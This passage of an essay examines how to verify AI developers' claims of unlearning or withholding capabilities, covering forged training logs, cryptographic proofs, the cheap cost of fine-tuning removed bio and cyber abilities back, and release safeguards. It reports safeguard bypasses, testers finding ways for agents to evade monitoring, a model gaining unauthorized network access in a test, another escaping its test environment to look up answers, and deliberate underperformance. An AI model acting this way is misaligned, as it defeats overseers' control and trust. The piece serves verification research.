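Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the developer takes a small batch of records, calculates how each would change the weights, and applies the average:

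$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g(w_t, x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $b$ is the number of records in the batch, $g(w_t, x_i)$ is the change computed from record $x_i$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Different batches can produce almost the same average change. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any margin of error above zero, suitable substitute batches become almost certain to exist as batches get larger. In a small network that read handwritten digits, they found substitutes that reproduced a training step to within about a millionth.

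The same weights can thus result from training with a given record or without it. If unlearning a record means having weights that training without it could have produced, a developer may satisfy the definition without doing anything. A training log doesn't necessarily help, because the developer could alter the real log to show different records with the same weights at every step. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure a developer followed, and that the only thing anyone can audit is whether the developer ran a particular procedure.

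Critics have mostly disputed the part about logs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reran training steps from real and forged logs. Repeating a real step gives a slightly different result because chips round numbers in varying order, but forged steps usually produced much larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude. A verifier who knows how large the errors from real steps are can therefore catch existing forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports their conclusion with a theoretical analysis of the limits on forging.

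It is harder to say how much error to allow. Suliman and colleagues found that an honest step could differ a hundred times more when they reran it on another type of chip. A verifier without the original type of chip must either accuse honest developers or leave room for forgers. Baluta and colleagues had argued earlier that verifiers should accept no error. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that this works when the verifier has the original hardware and software with the right settings, but they think it is unrealistic to insist on it every time.

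These replies make a complete training log better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested, though a better forgery method could weaken that evidence. They don't help a verifier who has only the finished weights.

A model's weights don't show which data produced them. Carbon auditors have a similar difficulty, since measuring every tree in a forest can't show whether the owner would have cut any down. But training, unlike a forest's baseline, is an actual event that someone can log as it happens. The verifier of an unlearning promise should ask for that log to begin when training does, since no later measurement can replace it.

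### Proving how the model was computed

A process proof provides such a record in a form that the developer can't rewrite. Eisenhofer and colleagues designed one in which the developer publishes hashes of its model and data as it goes along. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, but they commit the developer to them, because it can't find other data with the same hash. The protocol has five steps:

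1. The developer and its users agree on exact procedures for training and unlearning. The developer publishes hashes of the untrained model and of an empty dataset.
2. Each time the developer trains on new records, it publishes new hashes and a cryptographic proof that the agreed procedure produced the new model from the old one and those records.
3. When a user requests a deletion, the developer runs the agreed unlearning procedure and moves the record from the list of training data to a permanent list of unlearned records. It publishes new hashes and a proof that it did so correctly.
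4. The developer sends the user a short proof that the record is on the unlearned list. The earlier proofs show that the two lists have nothing in common, so the record can't still be in the training data.
5. The users, or an auditor they trust, check the proof for every later update, which prevents the developer from quietly putting the record back.

This addresses much of the worry about forged logs, because the developer commits to its data before it knows which records people will ask it to remove. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a similar system, adds defenses against the two published ways of forging. But Thudi and colleagues warned that a developer could still prepare substitute records and actually train on them, so somebody also has to check where the data came from.

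The main obstacle is cost. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on very small models, each trained on 100 records of ten numbers.

| Model | Time to prove the training | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

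The largest of these models has about 50 weights. Proving that a linear regression had unlearned ten of its training records took about five minutes when the developer retrained the model and 53 seconds when the developer used an approximate method. The time also rose in proportion to the amount of data, so this version is far from usable for a model with billions of weights and trillions of words of training text.

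*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a model with particular hidden weights gets a stated score on a stated set of texts. This would stop a developer from testing one model and releasing another. But the score is calculated from the model's output, so the proof can't rule out knowledge that the output doesn't show.

Weng and colleagues use special hardware instead of heavy cryptography. A protected area of the processor runs the training and signs a statement of what it ran, which is much quicker than proving every calculation. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection. The version of this hardware widely used in 2022 also had only about 94 megabytes of memory available to programs.

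### What a valid proof leaves open

A process proof shows that the developer ran the agreed procedure, but that procedure may be a poor one. If the parties agreed on an approximate method that leaves half the influence in place, the developer can still validly prove that it ran that method. The verifier should therefore examine the procedure before the developer runs it, just as a carbon registry should examine a baseline formula before issuing credits.

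The developer may also unlearn one model and serve another. Weng and colleagues describe a company that removes the data from a copy while its customers continue to use the original. To prevent this, their scheme has the hardware sign the model's later answers too. Even an honest developer has older checkpoints and backups that never unlearned anything, so a developer that promises to unlearn must also delete these copies, which can be difficult to find. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest combining their protocol with a proof of secure erasure, which would also save users from checking every future update.

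Verification can also miss duplicates of deleted data. In a 2022 version of their paper, Eisenhofer and colleagues said that a developer could add a deleted record again under a different user's name. They left this problem unsolved because an honest user might have the same data. Duplicates of a private photo may be rare, but they are normal for text from the web, and a developer may train on a second copy without knowing it.

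Retraining a model without certain data may not remove the ability that data teaches. Suppose a developer proves that it retrained a model without 5,000 papers on nerve agents. The model may have learned the same chemistry from textbooks that weren't on the list, so the danger might hardly have changed even though the proof is valid. The proof confirms which papers the developer left out, but a verifier who cares about the ability also has to try to restore it with further training and see how much effort that takes.

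## Measuring the cost of bringing back a removed capability

The most direct way to find out how long a removal will last is to pay someone to undo it. The recovery cost is the compute or money needed to restore the capability, usually to the level of a similar model that never lost it. If $50 of fine-tuning would let a model explain nerve agents again, the removal only stops people who lack $50, the right data, or access to the weights.

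### What a score on the day of removal leaves out

Developers often support a claim of unlearning with a test run immediately after the removal. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score at that point "can reflect suppression or obfuscation rather than durable removal". For example, the unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) held up well against four kinds of attack that only query the model, including rephrased questions and attempts to trick the model into answering. It did worse once the attacker could fine-tune the model on the forgotten material.

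A test score also can't be converted into a length of time, but a recovery cost can, in the same way as the cost of retraining a deleted model. If recovery costs $R$ today, and $h$ is again the time in which the cost halves, a group that can spend only $M$ has to wait

$$t = h \cdot \log_2\frac{R}{M}$$

If the recovery cost $R$ is smaller than a group's budget $M$, the group doesn't have to wait. Suppose recovery costs $16,000, a group has $1,000, and the cost halves every nine months, as the cost of training has. The cost has to halve four times before the group can afford recovery, so the removal holds against that group for three years. If recovery costs $800, the group can afford it immediately. Recovery may get cheaper at a different rate from training.

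Recovery cost matters most when the weights are public or stolen. While a model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders can fine-tune it only if the developer sells that service, and the developer can refuse suspicious jobs. Once outsiders have the weights, they need only the money, data and skill to fine-tune the model themselves. The developer also can't correct a mistake, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy, a point that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes from the International AI Safety Report.

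### Unlearning a finished model

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has really unlearned that date, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U$ the unlearning method and $Y$ the correct answer. Removal is complete if

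$$I\bigl(U(\theta);\,Y\bigr) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the dates of events, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the date of one event is almost no help in guessing the date of another, so if the model did much better than chance on the facts left out of the retraining, the knowledge must still have been in its weights. For knowledge from the model's original training, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, which suggests the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

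Defenses have improved since then. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the earlier failures by how a model's internal activity varies. It varies a lot along a few directions and only a little along many others. Most unlearning methods mainly change the model along the few high-variance directions, and relearning reverses those changes first. By their estimate, the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses is about

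$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the length of the relearning and $c$ is a positive constant. A change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as long to reverse.

Xiao and colleagues directed the unlearning into the low-variance directions of a model with 8 billion weights. The original model scored 57.6% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to cyberattacks, where guessing would score about 25%. An older unlearning method cut the score to 28.7%, but relearning brought it back to 54.6%. Their best variant cut the score to 25.9%, and relearning raised it to only 31.6%. After relearning, the model's score above guessing was roughly 91% of the original under the older method and 20% under the new one.

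That is a large improvement, but only against one type of attack of limited length. The formula implies that longer relearning would reverse more of the removal, although Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited relearning could not reliably restore the low-variance part.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, trained models against simulated relearning, which lowered the recovery of forgotten facts by an average of 30.4 percentage points. They warn that a model may relearn slowly only because it has become bad at learning anything, which would make it of little use to people who adapt public models for honest purposes. Li and colleagues therefore also tested how well their models learned new tasks, and found that accuracy rose by 3.5 points.

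An unlearned capability can also return without an attacker. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that fine-tuning on harmless material can bring back content that a model had supposedly unlearned. A company that adapts a public model for its own business could reverse the unlearning by accident.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by filtering the training data so that the model sees little or nothing about a dangerous subject. Anyone who wants the capability then has to teach it to the model rather than uncover it.

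O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Their strictest filter removed 8 to 10% of the documents to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguard tested for comparison.

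Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the dangerous information, because the filtered models could still read a passage and reason about it. The post-training safeguard did resist attacks that supplied the text, but no combination of defenses withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is weaker if the model can combine many passages into a plan.

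Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents out of the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about a 30th of the compute.

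The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how much capability the model lacked before anyone tried to restore it, not how much work it took to restore. In the recovery test, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine after training.

A filter also makes mistakes, and a model can learn from the documents the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore trained a model so that knowledge of one subject collected in a small, known part of its weights, which they then set to zero. They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Bringing the biology back took 92 million tokens, the same as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned by an older method. The technique made training on everything else about 6% slower.

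Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a similar method with removable modules and tested it on models with up to 5 billion weights. Removing a module made the capability about as hard to recover as filtering did. However, they fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, and they say that this represents a limited adversary and that a larger effort should recover part of the capability. The developer can also keep the module and put it back without effort. A verifier who wants protection against the developer would need proof that it had deleted every copy of the module.

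### Suppressing the knowledge during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a step to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed medical documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted a capability as recovered when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did.

At 1.03 billion weights, recovery took 2.09 million tokens after suppression, just over 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. At 113 million weights, it took only about three times as many, so suppression's advantage grew with model size over the range tested. Adding unlearning to filtering raised the number of tokens needed by less than half. Suppression hardly worsened predictions of general text. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of the longest attack.

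Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens were 0.010% of the number originally used to train the model.

### The eighty-dollar recovery

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated recovery cost in dollars. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words. These models help researchers design medicines, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

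Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing these proteins made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most compute-intensive recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ computing operations. At $4 an hour for a leading Nvidia chip, that cost $47 to $79.

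We can compare this with the original training by using a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The model had 3 billion weights and saw about 315 billion tokens, so its training took

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (315 \times 10^9) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, or about 5,700 exaFLOPs. Recovery therefore cost between 0.25 and 0.4% of the original training, which would have cost about $19,000 at the same price.

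The true recovery cost could be higher or lower than Maiwald and colleagues estimated. They trained only one model of each kind and left out the cost of finding suitable data. That cost is small for proteins, because most of the data are public, but could be large for other subjects. They also tried only one kind of fine-tuning, so somebody may find a cheaper way. They measured performance on viral proteins, which isn't the same as the ability to cause harm.

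The next table applies the same rule of thumb and the same price, about $3.30 per exaFLOP, to the other experiments.

| How the developer removed the capability | Weights | Fine-tuning needed | Price of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 13 million tokens | 7 cents |
| Strict filtering (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens | 46 cents |
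| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.2 cents |
| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 4 cents |
| Filtering (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | About 305 million tokens or more | $42 or more |

The token counts are comparable only within a study, because they depend on the subject, how thorough the filter was and what counts as recovery. For the last row, O'Brien and colleagues present 305 million tokens as an amount their models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as enough to restore the lost performance and put the price at under $100. If the models hadn't fully recovered at that point, the true cost is higher.

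Suppression raised the cost of recovery 20-fold, from a fifth of a cent to four cents. By the formula for waiting time, a group that already couldn't afford the recovery would have to wait for another 4.3 halvings of the cost, which would take a little over three years. The increase makes no difference to anyone who can afford both prices. The price is low in all of these experiments because most of the original training went into abilities that the removal was meant to leave alone, such as grammar or the general structure of proteins, so fine-tuning only has to add what is missing.

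These models were small, and recovery would cost more for a leading one. If recovery took 0.25 to 0.4% of the training cost, as in the protein study, it would cost roughly $250,000 to $400,000 for a model that cost $100 million to train. A group with $1 million could pay that immediately. If the developer had deleted the model and no copy was left, the group might have to wait about five years before it could train a replacement. The recovery estimate is a big extrapolation from a model that cost about $19,000. At the 0.010% found in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, recovery would cost $10,000.

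The studies also disagree about whether the share rises or falls as models get larger. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises. By the rule of thumb, it was 0.10 to 0.16% for their model with 150 million weights, 0.33 to 0.37% at 650 million and 0.25 to 0.42% at 3 billion. The ranges for the two larger models overlap, so only the first increase is clear. Rathi and Radford found that the share falls with size.

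Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much data each team used for the original training. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data. The largest protein model, with 3 billion weights, was 20 times the size of the smallest, with 150 million, but needed only 1.6 to 4 times as many tokens for recovery. If the training data had also grown 20-fold, those recovery tokens would have been a smaller share of it for the larger model.

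That can't be the whole explanation, since training a filtered model for longer may also widen the gap that recovery has to close. And in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models, the number of tokens needed stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 million regardless of model size. The price still rose about sevenfold from their smallest model to their largest, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. A verifier should therefore ask for the price in dollars as well as the share.

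### What a verifier should ask for

The developer should state the budget of every recovery test. Roland and colleagues gave theirs as half a million tokens of data, but a figure in compute and money would let the verifier compare the test with what likely attackers could spend. A $1,000 attack may restore a capability that a $10 attack could not. The testers should also measure the capability throughout the attack and report the highest level it reached. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through and then decline, so measuring only at the end can miss the peak.

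One failed attempt is weak evidence, because an attacker can try again. If one in five reasonable ways of attacking a model would succeed, five independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time, and it would take 14 to bring that chance below 5%. The verifier should ask for several attempts by different methods, preferably by people who don't work for the developer, and use the lowest cost at which any of them succeeded. At least one attempt should combine fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt, since that combination defeated every defense O'Brien and colleagues tried.

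A developer has attacked its own model before. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was releasing, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI found that the result was still weaker than o3, one of its closed models. The test measured how dangerous the model could become after a serious effort, which is useful to know before a release, but not how much it would cost to reach a given level of capability.

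The verifier also needs a comparison model that never had the capability. Deeb and Roger point out that without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell whether a given number of relearning steps is a lot. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unlearned model needed only 14% as many tokens as the strictly filtered one, so much of its biology knowledge had probably survived. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, report a better result for a model designed to make removal easy. After they removed single Wikipedia articles, the model knew about as much of the articles' contents as a model retrained without them. When they removed the Harry Potter books, the model also resisted a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten training steps.

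A leading developer could train several pairs of smaller models, with and without the data, and show how the result changes with size, instead of paying for another full training run. The verifier should also have the testers teach each model something unrelated. If the model that lost the capability learns the unrelated subject as slowly as it relearns the removed one, its resistance may only reflect the general loss of learning ability that Li and colleagues warn about. DETER needs this check too, because good scores on other subjects before fine-tuning don't show how well a model can learn new ones.

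A successful recovery test creates a copy of the model with the dangerous capability restored. Maiwald and colleagues decided not to release their models, the withheld data or their fine-tuning code. Before the test, the verifier and the developer should agree on who may hold the recovered copies and when to destroy them.

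## Verifying that a capability is being withheld

A developer that withholds a capability usually still has it, and can easily restore access by changing who may log in or switching off a filter. The verifier therefore has to keep checking who can use the capability. However, part of the claim is easier to prove than a deletion, because the developer can demonstrate that it has the capability it promises to withhold.

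### Four ways to withhold a capability

The simplest way to withhold a capability is not to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer can also release a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that stop the model from answering some requests. A developer can also train a model without certain material. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose weights it promised to publish.

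In each case the verifier has to establish that the capability exists, who can use it, and whether people are using the model that was tested.

| Form of withholding | How to confirm that the capability exists | Who may be able to use it | What has to match the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Run the model at the developer's site | Staff, contractors and the developer's AI agents | The version in internal use |
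| Selected users | Test the version that partners receive | The same people, plus the partners' staff and agents | The version on the partners' accounts |
| Release with safeguards | Test the model with the safeguards off | The same people, plus anyone who gets around the safeguards | Both the weights and the safeguards |
| Training without certain material | Compare the model with one trained on the material | Anyone who has the unfiltered version | The files that people download |

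A verifier needs to check that the model has the capability, because a developer could otherwise claim credit for withholding an ability that its model never had. Testing the public service may not show this. For example, when someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, an older model usually answers, so the response doesn't show what Fable 5 can do. A model may also perform below its ability in a test, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the capability.

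The list of users has to include the developer's own staff and AI agents, because a model can harm outsiders even when none of them can use it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, and an incident from January 2026 supports this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a test. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

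Testing the wrong version of a model can also be misleading. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some of the tests that led some people to think Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had used an early checkpoint, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger.

### What each method can miss

Outside evaluation is the best way to confirm that a capability exists. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in full in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But such a test covers only one version of a model and doesn't show who used the model afterwards.

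Evaluators with deeper access can also examine the developer's internal controls. In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. An outsider who could only query OpenAI's public models could not have discovered these.

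Access logs, which record who sent each request and when, provide evidence for the period between tests. They usually identify accounts, though, and one account may belong to a company with thousands of employees or to an engineer who runs dozens of agents. Logs also expire. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases, so a verifier who came every three months would see only about a third of it. Keeping everything longer would put customers' privacy at risk, but a developer could keep the names and times and delete the contents.

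Even a complete log is useful only if someone searches it properly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents like the one in January, after scanning about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed some relevant records, and so discovered the January incident. The outside review had therefore helped before METR read anything, because Anthropic had to assemble the evidence. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any other incident as serious. But a verifier may hesitate to rely on Claude's review of its own conduct. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up misbehavior, and that developers should therefore secure their monitoring tools as critical infrastructure.

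An evaluator who works inside the company may notice things that logs don't record, such as a team using an undeclared model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

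METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is in a better position than carbon auditors, whose clients pay them. The evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem for a withholding commitment, because a developer that wanted to break its promise could end their access first. The agreement should therefore require notice before access ends, and the verifier should stop giving credit for the commitment on the day access ends.

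Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make standardized claims about risk and safety that anyone could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This objection has less force against a claim about access, such as that only 50 named organizations can use a model, because such a claim is either true or false. A claim that a model's safeguards are "strong enough" is much closer to the kind Cotra has in mind.

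Hardware attestation can show that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested. When a server loads a model, a protected part of its processor computes a hash of the software and weights and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The verifier compares this hash with the tested model's hash. If the hardware also signs each answer, as in the scheme Weng and colleagues designed for unlearning, users can check which model their answers came from.

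A hash of the weights isn't enough to verify that a capability is being withheld. Fable 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to selected partners with some of the safeguards removed, so you can't tell from the weights alone which of the two a customer is using. The attestation would also have to cover the filters and the list of accounts exempt from them. Each new filter changes the hash, so somebody would have to test the filter and approve the new hash. Anthropic updated its filters about three weeks after launching Fable 5. Attestation also covers only the machines that take part in it, so the developer could still run an unrestricted model on others.

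### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and made it available only to partners in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted access because it considered the model so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The partners included Google and Microsoft, according to the software vendor WaveSpeed, so Anthropic was withholding the model from the public but not from some of its main competitors.

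Anthropic said, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," but it hoped its users would eventually be able to use models of the same class safely. It later said that it first had to develop safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. Anthropic itself judged when it had met this condition for ending the commitment.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through its answers. They pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

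| Dates in 2026 | What the public could use | What selected partners could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 to June 8 | Older models only | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 to June 12 | Fable 5 with safeguards | Mythos 5 with hacking safeguards removed |
| June 12 to June 30 | Fable 5 suspended | Mythos 5 suspended, then restored to some US organizations |
| From July 1 | Fable 5 with stricter safeguards | Mythos 5, with access expanding gradually |

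How long the withholding lasted depends on whether we mean the model or its abilities. Anthropic has withheld the model named Mythos Preview from the public ever since, but this means little because partners found its successor at least comparable. The general ability of models in that class, such as their skill at programming, was withheld for nine weeks. Anthropic restricted the hacking ability for longer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that when Anthropic updated both models in September, it still limited the new Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

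In a test of carrying out cyberattacks from beginning to end, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, while Opus 4.8, the model that answers in place of Fable 5, succeeded in 16.6%. The difference gives a rough idea of how much hacking ability is withheld from the public, though the real gap may be wider because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index to see whether Mythos Preview was a leap. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack.

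The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Withholding the model therefore probably made a real difference to the public's ability to exploit flaws, but less to its ability to find them.

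Seven months is also a rough estimate of how long the difference could last. If other developers stayed on the earlier trend, their best models would match Mythos Preview's exploitation ability around early November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 if we use the whole interval. After that, leakage could cancel the effect unless those developers restricted their models too.

The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic may not have had the capacity to serve everyone in April. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much as Fable 5, and even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it when it had enough computing capacity. A shortage of chips might therefore have delayed a general release even if Anthropic had not worried about hacking. But a shortage would not have stopped Anthropic from selling the model at a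 high price to any business that wanted it, so at least part of the restriction was probably additional. Anthropic's chip allocations from that spring would help determine how much.

### The June bypass

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

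The suspension shouldn't earn Anthropic any credit for voluntary restraint, because a government order caused it. But it did show that if Anthropic had promised to withhold Fable 5 from users of a particular nationality, neither the company nor a verifier could have confirmed that it was keeping the promise.

The bypass may not have undone the withholding. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this is right, Fable 5's safeguards failed, but the public gained nothing it couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses partly by how far they take a user beyond existing tools. This is a sensible way to decide whether withholding has been reversed, provided someone other than the developer runs the comparison.

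Outsiders did some testing of the safeguards themselves. Before the release, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behavior. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, although Anthropic said that AISI had made progress toward one in a brief test. A thousand attackers could put in 1,000 hours of attempts in a single hour. After the incident, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

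### Two baselines for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the release version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

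Moonshot withheld 9.5 percentage points of ability relative to the unfiltered version. The ability it offered to the public still rose by 47.7 points over Kimi K3. It would have risen by 57.2 points without the cuts, so Moonshot withheld about a sixth of the increase.

The unfiltered version is the right baseline for giving Moonshot credit, if Moonshot would otherwise have released it. The comparison with Kimi K3 matters for deciding how much the world should worry. A regulator who heard only that Moonshot had reduced its model's hacking skills might relax, even though the new model could exploit more than twice as many of the flaws as the old one.

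Even 9.5 points may be too much credit. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, so anyone who wanted more hacking ability than K3.1 Pro offered could already get about half of the missing points from that model. Moonshot also had other reasons to be cautious, since Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up the answers online. If Moonshot would have made the cuts anyway to avoid more trouble, its commitment added nothing.

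However, the drop in percentage points may understate the effect, because the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The test may also be too easy to show how far apart two models are when both score near the top, which was one reason people underestimated the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Anyone with the published weights can repeat the test on the released model, but only Moonshot can run the unfiltered version. A developer that wanted more credit could exaggerate that version's score, as the seller of a forest credit can exaggerate how many trees it would otherwise have cut down. The verifier should ask to test the unfiltered model at Moonshot's site and find out who uses it there, because Moonshot still has the capabilities it withheld from the public.

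An independent test of the released model would also help. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on exploits for flaws in Google Chrome, The Decoder reported. They found it far behind the leading American models but ahead of a rival open model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The same test on K3.1 Pro would show whether Moonshot's figures hold for tasks that Moonshot didn't choose.

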